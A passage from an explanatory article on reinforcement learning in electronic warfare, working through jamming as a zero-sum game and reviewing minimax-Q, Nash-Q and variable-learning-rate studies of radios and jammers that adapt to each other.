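# Adversarial reinforcement learning in electronic warfare: jammers and receivers that adapt to each other

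## Jamming as a game between two adapting sides

Electronic warfare is the military contest over the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries radio traffic, radar pulses and satellite navigation signals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), the US Department of Defense applies the term to military activities that use electromagnetic energy to control the spectrum and attack an enemy. Its three divisions are electronic attack, which degrades or denies an enemy's use of the spectrum; electronic protection, which preserves access for friendly forces; and electronic support, which identifies and catalogues the emissions of both sides. Jamming is a form of electronic attack that transmits interference to make a radio or radar fail. Anything the radio or radar does to keep working is electronic protection.

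For decades, jammers and receivers mostly followed rules that engineers had written in advance. Equipment that runs largely on software can also change its rules with experience, and since the early 2010s researchers have used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error, to do this on one or both sides. In the webinar *Cognitive RF Systems*, Karen Zita Haigh (2026), a specialist in the field, contrasted radios and radars that handle adversity with electronic warfare systems that handle adversaries. Bad weather and crowded channels are forms of adversity. They can be severe, but they do not change because a radio has found a way around them, whereas a jammer might.

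### How a jammer defeats a receiver

A receiver has to pick the wanted signal out of everything else that reaches its antenna. The outcome depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio:

SINR = S / (J + N)

In the ratio S/(J + N), S is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, J is the power of the jamming there, and N is the background noise present even without a jammer. When the ratio is well above a certain threshold, the receiver decodes nearly every packet, and when it is well below, almost none. The threshold depends on how the transmitter encodes its data. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (Pirayesh and Zeng, 2021) cites experiments with an older Wi-Fi standard. At the slowest data rate, the receiver failed only once the jamming was about five times as strong as the signal. At the fastest rate, it failed while the signal was still stronger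 than the jamming. Theorists usually simplify this to an all-or-nothing rule, under which a jammed time slot delivers no data.

A jammer has limited power. It can concentrate that power on one narrow band (spot jamming) or spread it over many (barrage jamming). A jammer that spreads its power evenly over ten channels puts a tenth of it into each. If a tenth is enough to push the ratio below the threshold on every channel, the jammer does not need to guess which one is in use, and there is no game to study. *Enhancing Resilience Against Jamming Attacks* (2025) notes that radios that escape jamming by changing channel cannot cope with a very powerful signal that covers several channels at once. The game begins when the jammer lacks the power to block every channel and has to choose among them.

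In a radio link, the receiver listens for a transmission sent from another place, while a radar listens for the echo of its own. A radio jammer tries to overpower the transmission, as Haigh puts it, while a radar jammer tries to confuse the returning echo, either by burying it in noise or by imitating it. Distance also affects the two kinds of jamming differently. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) derives the relation for a radar jammer carried by the target itself. The jamming travels one way, so its power at the radar falls with the square of the distance, while the radar's pulse travels out and back, so the echo's power falls with the fourth power. If the distance doubles, the jamming weakens by a factor of 4 and the echo by a factor of 16, so the jammer's advantage grows fourfold. As the target comes closer,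 the advantage shrinks until the radar can detect the target despite the jamming, at what the handbook calls the burn-through range. In a radio link both signals travel one way, so the relative positions of transmitter, jammer and receiver matter more.

A radar usually has its transmitter and receiver in one place, so it can change frequency without notifying a separate receiver and can observe its own performance directly. In a communication link, the receiver has to change frequency along with the transmitter, and the transmitter typically learns from acknowledgements whether a message arrived. The jammer often has less direct feedback than either, since it may have to infer from the other side's behaviour whether the jamming worked.

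Frequency agility, usually called frequency hopping in radio, means changing the transmission frequency often so that a jammer cannot settle on it. In one Wi-Fi experiment that Pirayesh and Zeng describe, a jammer that transmitted whenever it detected traffic cut throughput by 80 percent. With channel hopping, the network kept 60 percent of the throughput it had without jamming. But hopping helps only as long as the jammer fails to predict the next hop. *Enhancing Resilience Against Jamming Attacks* notes that a sophisticated jammer could anticipate the choice and target the selected channel. Each side's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, a situation studied in game theory.

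### A game with two channels

In one example, a link can use either of two channels, one carrying 3 units of data per time slot and the other carrying 1. In each slot, the link and the jammer each pick a channel at the same time, and a jammed channel carries nothing. The link's payoff is the amount of data that gets through.

| | Jammer on the better channel | Jammer on the poorer channel |
|---|---|---|
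| Link on the better channel | 0 | 3 |
| Link on the poorer channel | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning the jammer loses whatever the link gains. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the link stays on the better channel, the jammer goes there. The link then does better on the poorer channel, but the jammer follows, which frees the better channel again. So each side has to randomise, and solving the game means finding how often each side should choose each channel.

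Let the link use the better channel with probability p. If the jammer sits on the better channel, the link gets data through only when it is on the poorer one, for an average of 1 − p. If the jammer sits on the poorer channel, the average is 3p. The jammer will choose whichever is smaller, so the link wants to make the smaller of the two as large as possible, and this happens where they are equal:

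1 − p = 3p, so p = 1/4, and the average payoff is 3/4.

Now let the jammer sit on the better channel with probability q. A link on the better channel averages 3(1 − q), and a link on the poorer one averages q. The jammer wants the larger of these to be as small as possible:

3(1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4, and the average payoff is again 3/4.

The link therefore uses its better channel only a quarter of the time, and the jammer covers that channel three quarters of the time. The jammer has more to lose by leaving the better channel open, so it covers that channel heavily, and the link mostly uses the other one. Improving the better channel makes the link use it even less. With capacities v and w, the link should use the channel of capacity v a fraction w/(v + w) of the time, for an average payoff of vw/(v + w). Tripling the better channel from 3 units to 9 lowers its use from 25 to 10 percent and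 raises the payoff only from 0.75 to 0.9.

The example illustrates several terms that recur throughout this literature. A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing an action from what an agent has observed. A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent policy. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, here the pair with p = 1/4 and q = 3/4. The value of the game is the average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Both calculations gave 3/4 because of the minimax theorem, which states that the highest payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the opponent can limit that player. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) presents this theorem as the central result on zero-sum games.

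A policy's exploitability is how far its payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays a best response. The table lists exploitability for five possible links.

| Share of slots on the better channel | Payoff if the jammer is always on the better channel | Payoff if the jammer is always on the poorer channel | Guaranteed payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
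| 75% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The safe policy earns 0.75 per slot against every jammer, even a foolish one. If the jammer never leaves the poorer channel, a link that detects this could earn 3 per slot, four times as much. That potential gain is a main reason for building radios that learn, but pursuing it also exposes the radio, because any policy other than p = 1/4 guarantees less than 0.75.

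### Many channels, and why patterns lose

With N channels that each carry 1 unit, a link that picks one uniformly at random is jammed with probability 1/N wherever the jammer aims, so it can guarantee an average of 1 − 1/N units. The link can do no better against a jammer that picks uniformly at random, because every channel then gets through with probability 1 − 1/N. The value of the game is therefore 1 − 1/N, which is half a unit with two channels and 0.9 with ten.

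Using each channel equally often is not enough to guarantee a payoff of 1 − 1/N. A link that steps through the channels in order uses each one exactly 1/N of the time, and its average payoff against a jammer that picks at random is still 1 − 1/N. Against a jammer that has learned the order, its payoff is zero because the jammer is on the right channel in every slot. The payoff depends on how well the jammer can predict the next channel from everything it has observed. If the most likely next channel has probability m, the jammer targets it and the link's average payoff in that slot is 1 − m. With ten channels, never using the same channel twice in a row but otherwise choosing at random lowers the payoff only slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.89. Always choosing at random between two channels known to the jammer lowers it to 0.5.

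Likewise, if the jammer sweeps through the channels in a fixed order, a link that has learned the order avoids it every time. Pirayesh and Zeng observe that a jammer that pulses periodically is also easier to detect than one that pulses at random, because its pattern is predictable.

Real hopping radios derive their channel sequence from a secret shared by the transmitter and receiver, so the sequence looks random to anyone without the secret. Learning can still help a link, partly because channels are rarely equal and their quality changes, and partly because an actual jammer is rarely the perfect opponent that the theory assumes. Uniform hopping doesn't take advantage of either fact.

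### Reinforcement learning

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, written P(s′ | s, a), depends only on s and a. The agent does not know these probabilities. It seeks a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

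Q-learning is one of the oldest ways to find such a policy. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, its current estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if it takes a in s and acts well afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The expression in parentheses is the difference between the estimate based on the agent's latest experience and the value already in the table. The update moves the table value toward the new estimate by a fraction α of that difference.

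Suppose that in the two-channel game the jammer always jams the channel that the link used in the previous slot. The state is that previous channel, and α and γ are both ½. The link has just used the better channel and now tries the poorer one, whose table entry in this state is 0. The jammer is on the better channel, so 1 unit gets through. The state is now "last used the poorer channel", and we assume its best entry is 3. The target is 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, so the entry of 0 moves halfway to the target, to 1.25. Many such corrections bring the table to the values below.

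| State | Use the better channel | Use the poorer channel |
|---|---|---|
| Last used the better channel | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Last used the poorer channel | 4.67 | 2.33 |

The larger entry in each row is the better action, so the link learns to alternate between the channels. It gets 3 units and 1 unit in turn, an average of 2 per slot, which is well over twice the value of the game. It needs the state to do this. A link that ignores its own last move and picks the better channel with probability p averages 4p(1 − p) against this jammer, which is never more than 1.

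To fill in the table, the agent has to try actions that look inferior, in case they are not. This is called exploration, while taking the action with the best current estimate is called exploitation. A common compromise is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the entries instead, in a method called a deep Q-network.

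In Ding's version of the guarantee for Q-learning, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability one if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The definition of a Markov decision process also requires the transition probabilities and rewards to stay the same over time.

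### What changes when the opponent learns

Adding a second player turns the Markov decision process into a stochastic game, or Markov game, in which the rewards and the next state depend on the actions of two or more players. States matter in jamming because what happens in one time slot can constrain the next. In *Competing Mobile Network Game*, by Gwon, Dastangoo and colleagues, for example, a network whose control channels are all blocked in one slot has to act without coordination in the next.

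Write a for the link's action, b for the jammer's, and ν(b | s) for the probability with which the jammer's current policy picks b in state s. The true transition probabilities are P(s′ | s, a, b), and they can be perfectly constant. But a link that learns as if it were alone keeps no account of b. What it experiences is an average over the jammer's policy:

P_ν(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of ν(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

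The reward is an average of the same kind. While ν stays fixed, so do these averages, and the link faces an ordinary Markov decision process that incorporates the jammer's behavior. When the jammer learns, ν and the averages change, so the same action in the same state has different consequences than before. Such an environment is called non-stationary. In the two-channel game, the link's average reward on the better channel is 3(1 − q), so it falls from 3 to 0 if the jammer raises q from 0 to 1, even if the radio waves, the equipment and the rules stay the same.

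The guarantee for Q-learning then no longer applies, and one of its conditions, that learning rates shrink over time, becomes harmful. Shrinking rates give each new observation less weight than the one before, which is sensible when all observations describe the same environment. After a jammer changes its policy, however, the old observations are misleading, and the learner corrects its table more and more slowly. Deep Q-networks have a related weakness because they train on stored experience, much of which may describe a policy the jammer no longer uses.

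Two independent learners can chase each other without end. Give both sides of the two-channel game the Q-learning update with a single state, no weight on the future and α equal to one half. Let each side listen to both channels, so that it can also update the entry for the action it did not take, and let it always choose the action that looks best. If each begins by supposing that the other is on the poorer channel, the pair soon falls into a loop of six slots:

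| Slot | Link's estimates (better, poorer) | Link uses | Jammer strikes | Data through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57, 0.48 | better | poorer | 3 |
| 2 | 2.29, 0.24 | better | better | 0 |
| 3 | 1.14, 0.62 | better | better | 0 |
| 4 | 0.57, 0.81 | poorer | better | 1 |
| 5 | 0.29, 0.90 | poorer | better | 1 |
| 6 | 0.14, 0.95 | poorer | poorer | 0 |

After the sixth slot the estimates return to their starting values and the cycle repeats. The link finds the better channel free, stays there for two slots after the jammer arrives, then switches to the poorer one until the jammer follows. Neither side gets near the equilibrium. The link uses the better channel half the time, compared with a quarter at equilibrium, and the jammer is on it two thirds of the time, compared with three quarters.

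The link averages 5/6, or 0.83, over the loop, slightly more than the value of the game. That average doesn't show that the link has learned to resist jamming, because its moves are completely predictable and a jammer that had worked out the loop would hold it to zero. The jammer can be exploited too, since a link that predicted its sequence of strikes could collect 10 units in six slots instead of 5. A good result against one learner is therefore weak evidence of how a policy would do against another.

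The loop also illustrates regret, the usual performance measure in online learning theory. Regret is how much more a learner lost than it would have lost with the best fixed choice in hindsight. The link gets 5 units in each loop. It would have got 6 if it had stayed on the better channel against the same six strikes, so its regret is 1 unit per loop. The jammer let 5 units through but would have let through only 3 if it had always jammed the better channel, so its regret is 2 units per loop. Some algorithms are proven to shrink average regret per slot towards zero, but these two learners have no such guarantee because they use a fixed learning rate and no randomness.

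Comparing results "against the same six strikes" ignores how the jammer would have reacted to a different choice. If the link had stayed on the better channel, this jammer would have moved there and remained, and the link would have got nothing. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues for a different measure, policy regret, which compares the learner's result with what would have happened had the opponent reacted to the alternative choice. Policy regret is more meaningful against a jammer that adapts, but it is also much harder to keep low.

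### Three kinds of opponent

Whether a learned policy deserves trust depends heavily on the opponent that it learned against, and here three kinds need to be kept apart.

The first kind of jammer ignores the other side. A constant jammer transmits all the time, a random one switches on and off at random intervals, and a sweeping one runs through the channels in order. Online learning theory calls such an opponent oblivious. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that chooses its whole sequence of moves in advance. The link's actions can't affect later jamming, so the link only has to learn the pattern.

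Another kind of opponent reacts, but by a fixed rule. One example is a jammer that always attacks the channel last used. Another is the reactive jammer of the engineering literature, which listens and transmits as soon as it detects a signal. It sees the link's choice before making its own, an advantage that the games above rule out, though Pirayesh and Zeng point out that it must switch from listening to transmitting within millionths of a second. Both this kind of opponent and the first are fixed-rule jammers, because their rules never change.

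The third kind is the learning jammer, whose rule changes with experience. Gwon and colleagues added it to the accepted list of jammer types as the "strategic jammer", which can adapt to the access patterns of the radios it attacks and learn their countermeasures.

Learning to beat a jammer that follows a fixed rule with a short memory is an ordinary learning problem, even though the jammer appears to adapt. Suppose the jammer's choice depends, perhaps with some randomness, only on what both sides did in the last m slots. Define the state s as the last m pairs of moves, and let ψ(b | s) be the fixed probability that the jammer plays b in that state. If the link plays a, then with probability ψ(b | s) the new state is the old one with its earliest pair removed and (a, b) added. These probabilities do not change over time or as the link learns, so the guarantee for Q-learning applies again.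 *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) uses this construction for repeated games in general. It also identifies an especially easy case, in which the opponent reacts only to the learner's own moves, so the present state and the learner's action fully determine the next state. The jammer that strikes the last channel used is of this type with m = 1, which is why a table with two rows was enough to beat it.

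*Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) is another example. Its opponents are first-order Markov jammers, whose next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. Such a jammer can look erratic, but a link that includes the jammer's current state in its own state still faces a stationary problem.

The number of states in this construction grows quickly with memory length. With N channels there are N² possible pairs of moves in a slot and N²ᵐ histories of length m. For ten channels that is 100 states with a memory of one slot, 10,000 with two and a million with three. The link also has to know m or overestimate it. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) notes that an opponent which sees only the last few rounds can still choose its moves to remind itself of events in the distant past. A jammer could, for instance, switch to a harsher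 pattern once it has detected the link on a certain channel, then continue because its own recent moves show that pattern. The problem is still formally stationary, but the link may get only one chance to learn what triggers the harsher pattern, while the guarantee for Q-learning requires that it can try every action in every state repeatedly.

A learning jammer also follows a fixed rule, its learning algorithm, so a link could in principle recover a stationary problem by including the jammer's entire table of estimates in its own state. But the link usually cannot observe that table, and no short window can replace it because the table depends on the whole history of play. The second and third kinds of opponent therefore differ in how much of the past matters and how much of it the other side can see. This difference has large consequences. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*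 (2024) proves that low policy regret is statistically hard to achieve, meaning it takes an impractical amount of experience, when the adversary has unbounded memory or is non-stationary. Limiting the adversary's memory does not help unless its way of responding also stays constant.

One way to handle an opponent that also learns is to aim for the equilibrium instead of trying to exploit the opponent. Minimax-Q, a variant of Q-learning, does this by assuming the opponent's worst-case action in each update. Another way is self-play, in which each side trains against a current or past version of a policy from the same training process.

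Whether a jammer is fixed-rule or learning depends on whether its rule was still changing while the link learned, and whether it could change again in response to the finished link. The label a published experiment gives its jammer is not enough to tell. If a jammer learned for a million steps but its policy was frozen before the link began to train, it is a fixed-rule jammer for that link, however sophisticated the policy. A simple jammer that keeps updating a small table is a learning one.

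The most direct check is to freeze the finished policy and train a new opponent to beat it. Ding does this for two-player video games, with deep Q-networks as the attackers, and uses the result to measure how exploitable a policy is. An attacker may fail because it learned poorly, so the result is only a lower bound on exploitability. The check would still have exposed the weakness of the link that earned 2 units per slot by alternating between its channels. That average, far above the game's value of 0.75, reflected the jammer's weakness, and a jammer that learned to expect the alternation would reduce it to zero.

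## Radios that learn to expect the worst jammer, 2011 to 2013

A radio can avoid being exploited by never relying on a jammer's weaknesses. From 2011 to 2013, researchers designed radios that learned from experience, as the alternating link did, but aimed for the policy with the best guaranteed payoff. They mainly used minimax-Q, a variant of Q-learning from Michael Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994).

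### How minimax-Q works

Minimax-Q adds a third index, the opponent's action, to the Q-learning table. The entry Q(s, a, b) estimates the total discounted reward if the agent plays a in state s while the opponent plays b, and both play as well as they can afterwards. In the two-channel game, each state has four entries, laid out like the payoff table.

After each slot the algorithm corrects the entry for the pair of actions that occurred:

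Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α · ( r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a, b) )

Q-learning would use the largest entry in the new state s′ at this point. Minimax-Q uses V(s′), its estimate of what the agent can guarantee from there on. To compute V for a state, the algorithm treats that state's entries as the payoff table of a single-slot game and looks for the probabilities π(a) with the best worst case:

maximise v, subject to: sum over a of π(a) · Q(s, a, b) ≥ v for every opponent action b

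The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear, and standard software can solve it exactly. The largest possible v becomes V(s), and the probabilities that achieve it become the agent's policy in that state.

Suppose α and γ are both ½ and the four entries in the two-channel game start at the immediate payoffs of 0, 3, 1 and 0, so that V is 0.75 and the link uses the better channel 25 percent of the time. The link then uses the poorer channel while the jammer is on the better one, and 1 unit gets through. The target is 1 + ½ × 0.75 = 1.375, so the entry for that pair of choices rises from 1 to 1.19. Solving the linear program again raises V to 0.85, and the link now uses the better channel 28 percent of the time. As corrections to all four entries accumulate, V approaches 1.5, the discounted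 total of 0.75 per slot, and the better channel's share returns to 25 percent.

The third index removes the non-stationarity that a learning jammer creates, because each pair of actions has the same consequences no matter how often the jammer's policy produces it. Littman had no proof of convergence in 1994, but later work with Csaba Szepesvári supplied one, as Littman recounts in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. As with Q-learning, the proof requires every combination of actions to keep occurring in every state. It does not show how long convergence takes, and Bab and Brafman (2008) complain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* that such theorems do not indicate how well the algorithms perform in practice.

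### What the guarantee costs

Once a minimax-Q policy has converged, it stays the same whatever the opponent does. Against the jammer that always jams the last channel used, it would earn 0.75 units per slot, while the Q-learning link earned 2.

Littman measured both sides of this tradeoff in a simplified soccer game. Two players on a 4 by 5 grid choose their moves at the same time, and a defender who stands where the attacker wants to go takes the ball. An attacker who moves predictably therefore never gets past a defender who has learned the pattern. Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, then froze them and trained a challenger to beat each one. Ding later applied the same check for exploitability to video games.

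| Algorithm | Opponent in training | Games won against random moves | Games won against a hand-built player | Games won against the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random moves | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random moves | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The policy in the bottom row had the best record of the four until it met an opponent trained specifically to beat it, against which it never won. Littman attributes this largely to Q-learning's search for deterministic policies, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

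Against an opponent that moved at random, the Q-learning policy trained on that same opponent finished 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, while its minimax-Q counterpart finished 6,500. Both won nearly all of their games, but minimax-Q took longer because it played cautiously, as if the opponent were trying to defend.

In theory, a minimax-Q policy should break even with any challenger in a fair game. Neither policy did, which Littman attributed to incomplete convergence. A million steps were too few, even though the game has at most 760 positions and 25 pairs of moves, or 19,000 table entries. The retrospective adds that an uncooperative opponent can confine the learner to a small part of the game during training, and the resulting policy may play extremely poorly elsewhere. Littman now prefers the guarantees of R-Max, a later algorithm that builds a model of the game and treats rarely visited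 states as if they gave the maximum reward, which leads the learner to visit them.

### Reserving channels against a jammer

Wang, Wu, Liu and Clancy (2011), in *An Anti-jamming Stochastic Game for Cognitive Radio Networks*, applied minimax-Q to jamming. A cognitive radio senses which frequencies are in use and adapts its transmissions. The radios in this model are secondary users, which may use licensed channels when the licence holders are not transmitting. The state describes which channels are available, how good they are and which ones the attackers have jammed. The radios use this information to decide how many channels to reserve for control messages, how many to reserve for data, and how to switch between channels.

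Control messages coordinate the network, so losing them can waste the data channels too. A spare control channel protects against this but reduces data capacity. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the jammer is likely to do next and on how the channels will change, which is why Wang and colleagues needed a game with states.

The minimax-Q policy outperformed both a random defence and a myopic policy, which maximises only the current slot's payoff. Its advantage over the myopic policy suggests that looking ahead is worthwhile in this game. But ranking the three defences does not measure their exploitability, and the soccer results show that the two measures can differ widely.

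### Two networks that both communicate and jam

Gwon and colleagues (2013) extended the game to two opposing networks, blue and red, each trying to communicate while jamming the other. Each network has two communicating nodes and two jammers, and the two networks share 10 channels for 2,000 time slots. A communicating node earns 1 for its network when it has a channel to itself. A jammer earns 1 by blocking an enemy transmission that would otherwise have succeeded, and nothing if it blocks a friendly one. A network can earn at most 4 per slot. Jamming the enemy's control channel brings little immediate reward, but a learning network that loses its control channel receives no information and has to sit out the next slot.

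The blue network used one of three learning algorithms. One of them, Minimax-Q, needed a small change because blue's communicators and jammers play two connected games. Gwon and colleagues combined all four nodes' choices into a single action, excluded obviously harmful combinations such as jamming a friendly node, and solved one linear program per slot.

Nash-Q drops the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. In its general form, the agent keeps one table for its own rewards and another for the opponent's, and values each new state at an equilibrium of the game that the two tables define, so it has to estimate the opponent's policy and rewards as well as its own. It is also less certain to converge. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* reports tests in two grid games that violate the conditions of the convergence proof. Learning always converged in the game with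 a single equilibrium solution but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Jamming is close to zero-sum, except that neither side gains when a blue and a red transmission collide, so Nash-Q has to estimate more than minimax-Q for little apparent benefit.

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) introduced friend-or-foe Q-learning, which requires an agent to know in advance which other agents are on its side. The algorithm values a state by the best joint action available when the other agents are friends, and by the minimax rule when they are foes. Gwon and colleagues used it for a network without a central controller, where each node learns separately. With a central controller, there are no other friendly agents, and the algorithm becomes identical to minimax-Q.

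All three algorithms reached a steady reward within 1,000 slots. Minimax-Q did so faster than Nash-Q and earned slightly more, and friend-or-foe Q-learning did about as well as both despite having no central controller. Gwon and colleagues concluded that minimax-Q suits an "aggressive environment" better than Nash-Q.

But in all six match-ups, the red network either stayed on the same channels throughout or picked channels uniformly at random. It never learned or reacted to what blue did. The experiment shows that the algorithms can learn in this setting, but not that two learners adapted to each other or that minimax-Q resists a jammer that adapts to it.

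The static red network earned almost nothing. Blue did less well against the random one, which Gwon and colleagues attribute to the effectiveness of random jamming. A simpler explanation is that blue can learn almost nothing about an opponent that chooses uniformly at random. Under the model's rules, a blue transmission then gets through about 66 percent of the time on any channel, and a blue jammer finds a target less than 20 percent of the time. Excluding the control channel, blue can average only about 1.6 out of 4 whichever channels it chooses, provided its own nodes don't conflict with each other. Blue's advantage in these matches probably came mostly from coordinating its own nodes.

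A year later the same team ran one learner against another. In *Competing Cognitive Tactical Networks*, Dastangoo, Fossa and Gwon (2014) gave the blue network minimax-Q and the red network a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which estimates each channel's reward from past results and keeps no record of the state. With four communicating nodes and two jammers on each side, the two networks performed about equally well. The researchers attribute this to each network's ability to learn the other's strategy. That explanation fits the bandit better than minimax-Q, whose target policy doesn't depend on what the opponent does. Because the two networks had the same equipment, a draw would also be expected if minimax-Q had converged to a cautious policy that doesn't exploit a weaker opponent. The result can't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody froze either side's policy and trained a challenger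 against it.

### What the radio has to observe and store

Minimax-Q needs the opponent's action to determine which entry to correct. A link that senses only its own channel can locate the jammer only when the link is jammed. With ten channels and a jammer that picks one at random, this happens in one slot out of ten on average. In the other slots, the jammer could be on any of the nine remaining channels, so the algorithm can't determine which entry to correct.

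Gwon and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the network the correct outcome on every channel, which they call an "optimistic assumption of perfect sensing". The sensing scheme in the 2014 article suggests that a real system could make mistakes. A detector measures the energy on a channel, filters then search for the known waveforms of friendly nodes, and any strong signal that remains is classified as enemy. Dastangoo and colleagues acknowledge that telling an enemy communicator from an enemy jammer may require knowing the enemy's waveforms. Their decision table also has no category for a friendly and an enemy signal on the same channel, which is what happens when a transmission is jammed. Either kind of mistake would assign the reward to the wrong entry, and both articles leave the effect of such errors on learning to future work.

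The other difficulty is the size of the table. If each of 10 channels can be free, jammed or blocked by a collision, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states. Gwon and colleagues made the table manageable by recording only how many control channels and how many data channels had suffered collisions or jamming. These counts don't show which channels were affected, so a radio that relied on them could not learn to avoid a jammer that always strikes the last channel used.

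The actions take up even more room. If a network never puts two of its nodes on the same channel, it still has 45 ways to place its communicators and 28 ways to place its jammers on the remaining channels, or 1,260 actions. Two such networks have about 1.6 million pairs of actions for each state, or about 845 million with 20 channels.

An experiment of 2,000 slots can update at most 2,000 table entries, so the steady rewards that Gwon and colleagues observed can't show that the table had converged to the equilibrium of the full game. Littman's soccer players made a million updates to a far smaller table and could still be beaten. The blue policies had probably learned enough to do well against the opponents they met, which is what ordinary Q-learning does.

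Later researchers replaced the table with neural networks, but learning still takes a lot of experience. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe low sample efficiency as a common failing of methods that train radars to counter jamming.

### A radio and a jammer that both learn

A different approach does not use the opponent's action at all. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) describes a dilemma in earlier algorithms, which either converged to a policy that might not be optimal against the actual opponent or might not converge at all. Minimax-Q has the first fault, and the two Q-learners that followed each other around a six-slot loop had the second. The paper's "win or learn fast" policy hill climbing is designed to avoid both.

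The algorithm keeps an ordinary Q-learning table, indexed by state and the agent's own action, and a randomised policy. After each slot it updates the table and then does the hill climbing, shifting a little probability towards the action with the highest entry. The shift is small if the agent is winning and large otherwise. The agent counts as winning if its current policy has a higher expected payoff, according to the table, than the average of its past policies.

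Suppose a link in the two-channel game currently uses the better channel 40 percent of the time and has averaged 25 percent. If the jammer covers the better channel half the time, that channel is worth 1.5 units to the link and the poorer one 0.5. The current policy earns 0.9 and the average policy 0.75, so the link is winning and moves slowly towards the better channel. If the jammer then raises its coverage to 90 percent, the channels are worth 0.3 and 0.9. The current policy earns 0.66 and the average policy 0.75, so the link is losing and moves quickly towards the poorer channel.

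Changing speed in this way can stop two learners from circling. Each tends to overshoot the equilibrium while it is winning, so slow steps limit the overshoot and fast steps correct it. With a constant learning rate, the players' average payoffs converge in a restricted class of repeated games, but their strategies may not. Bowling and Veloso (2001) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate* that the strategies also converge to an equilibrium if both players use the variable rate. The proof covers only simple repeated games. For stochastic games in general, *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* offers experimental evidence of convergence.

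*Multi-agent Learning based Anti-jamming Communications Against Cognitive Jammers* describes a radio that used this algorithm against a jammer that was also learning. The jammer alternated between jamming and listening, and used no-regret learning to home in on channels that contained signals. Algorithms of this type typically keep a weight for each channel, raise it when jamming that channel would have paid off, and choose channels in proportion to their weights. Neither the jammer's regret guarantee nor the convergence proof for the radio's algorithm determines the outcome when the two compete, so it could only be found by experiment.

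The experiment used software-defined radios transmitting over the air. According to an abstract of the same project by Jayaweera, in *A Game of Jamming*, the learning radio and a conventional "legacy" radio each faced both the learning jammer and a non-learning one. Against the learning jammer, the learning radio performed 68 percent better than the legacy radio. Against the learning radio, the learning jammer performed 39 percent better than the non-learning one.

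This is much closer than the 2013 simulations to a contest between adapting sides, and learning helped each side against an opponent that was also learning. But the percentages come from different comparisons, so they don't show which side had the advantage, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. They also don't show whether the radio's choices settled near an equilibrium or kept moving in a cycle that another jammer could predict.

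The radio's continual adaptation may also be a weakness. Littman warned in 1994 that an opponent could lead a continually adapting agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it. A no-regret jammer that only pursues signals does not attempt this, so a jammer that did might gain more than its 39 percent.

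## A jammer of 2014 and a radar of 2026 that learn with regret guarantees

Unlike the convergence proofs for minimax-Q and similar algorithms, regret bounds indicate how long learning takes, which matters for a jammer or radar that has minutes to learn. A regret bound limits how much more a learner can lose over N rounds than it would have lost with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the bound grows more slowly than N, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the bound is proportional to √N, for example, a hundred times as many rounds cut the bound on average regret to a tenth.

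Researchers proved regret bounds for a jammer in 2014 and for a radar in 2026. Neither design was tested against a learning opponent in its published simulations, so what the bounds imply when both sides learn has to be worked out from theory.

### A jammer with a continuous range of options

In *Jamming Bandits*, Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014) designed a jammer that starts without knowing the link's signal format or power. They treated its task as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the jammer picks one option, called an arm, and sees only that arm's reward. The problem has no states, so the jammer looks for the arm with the highest average reward.

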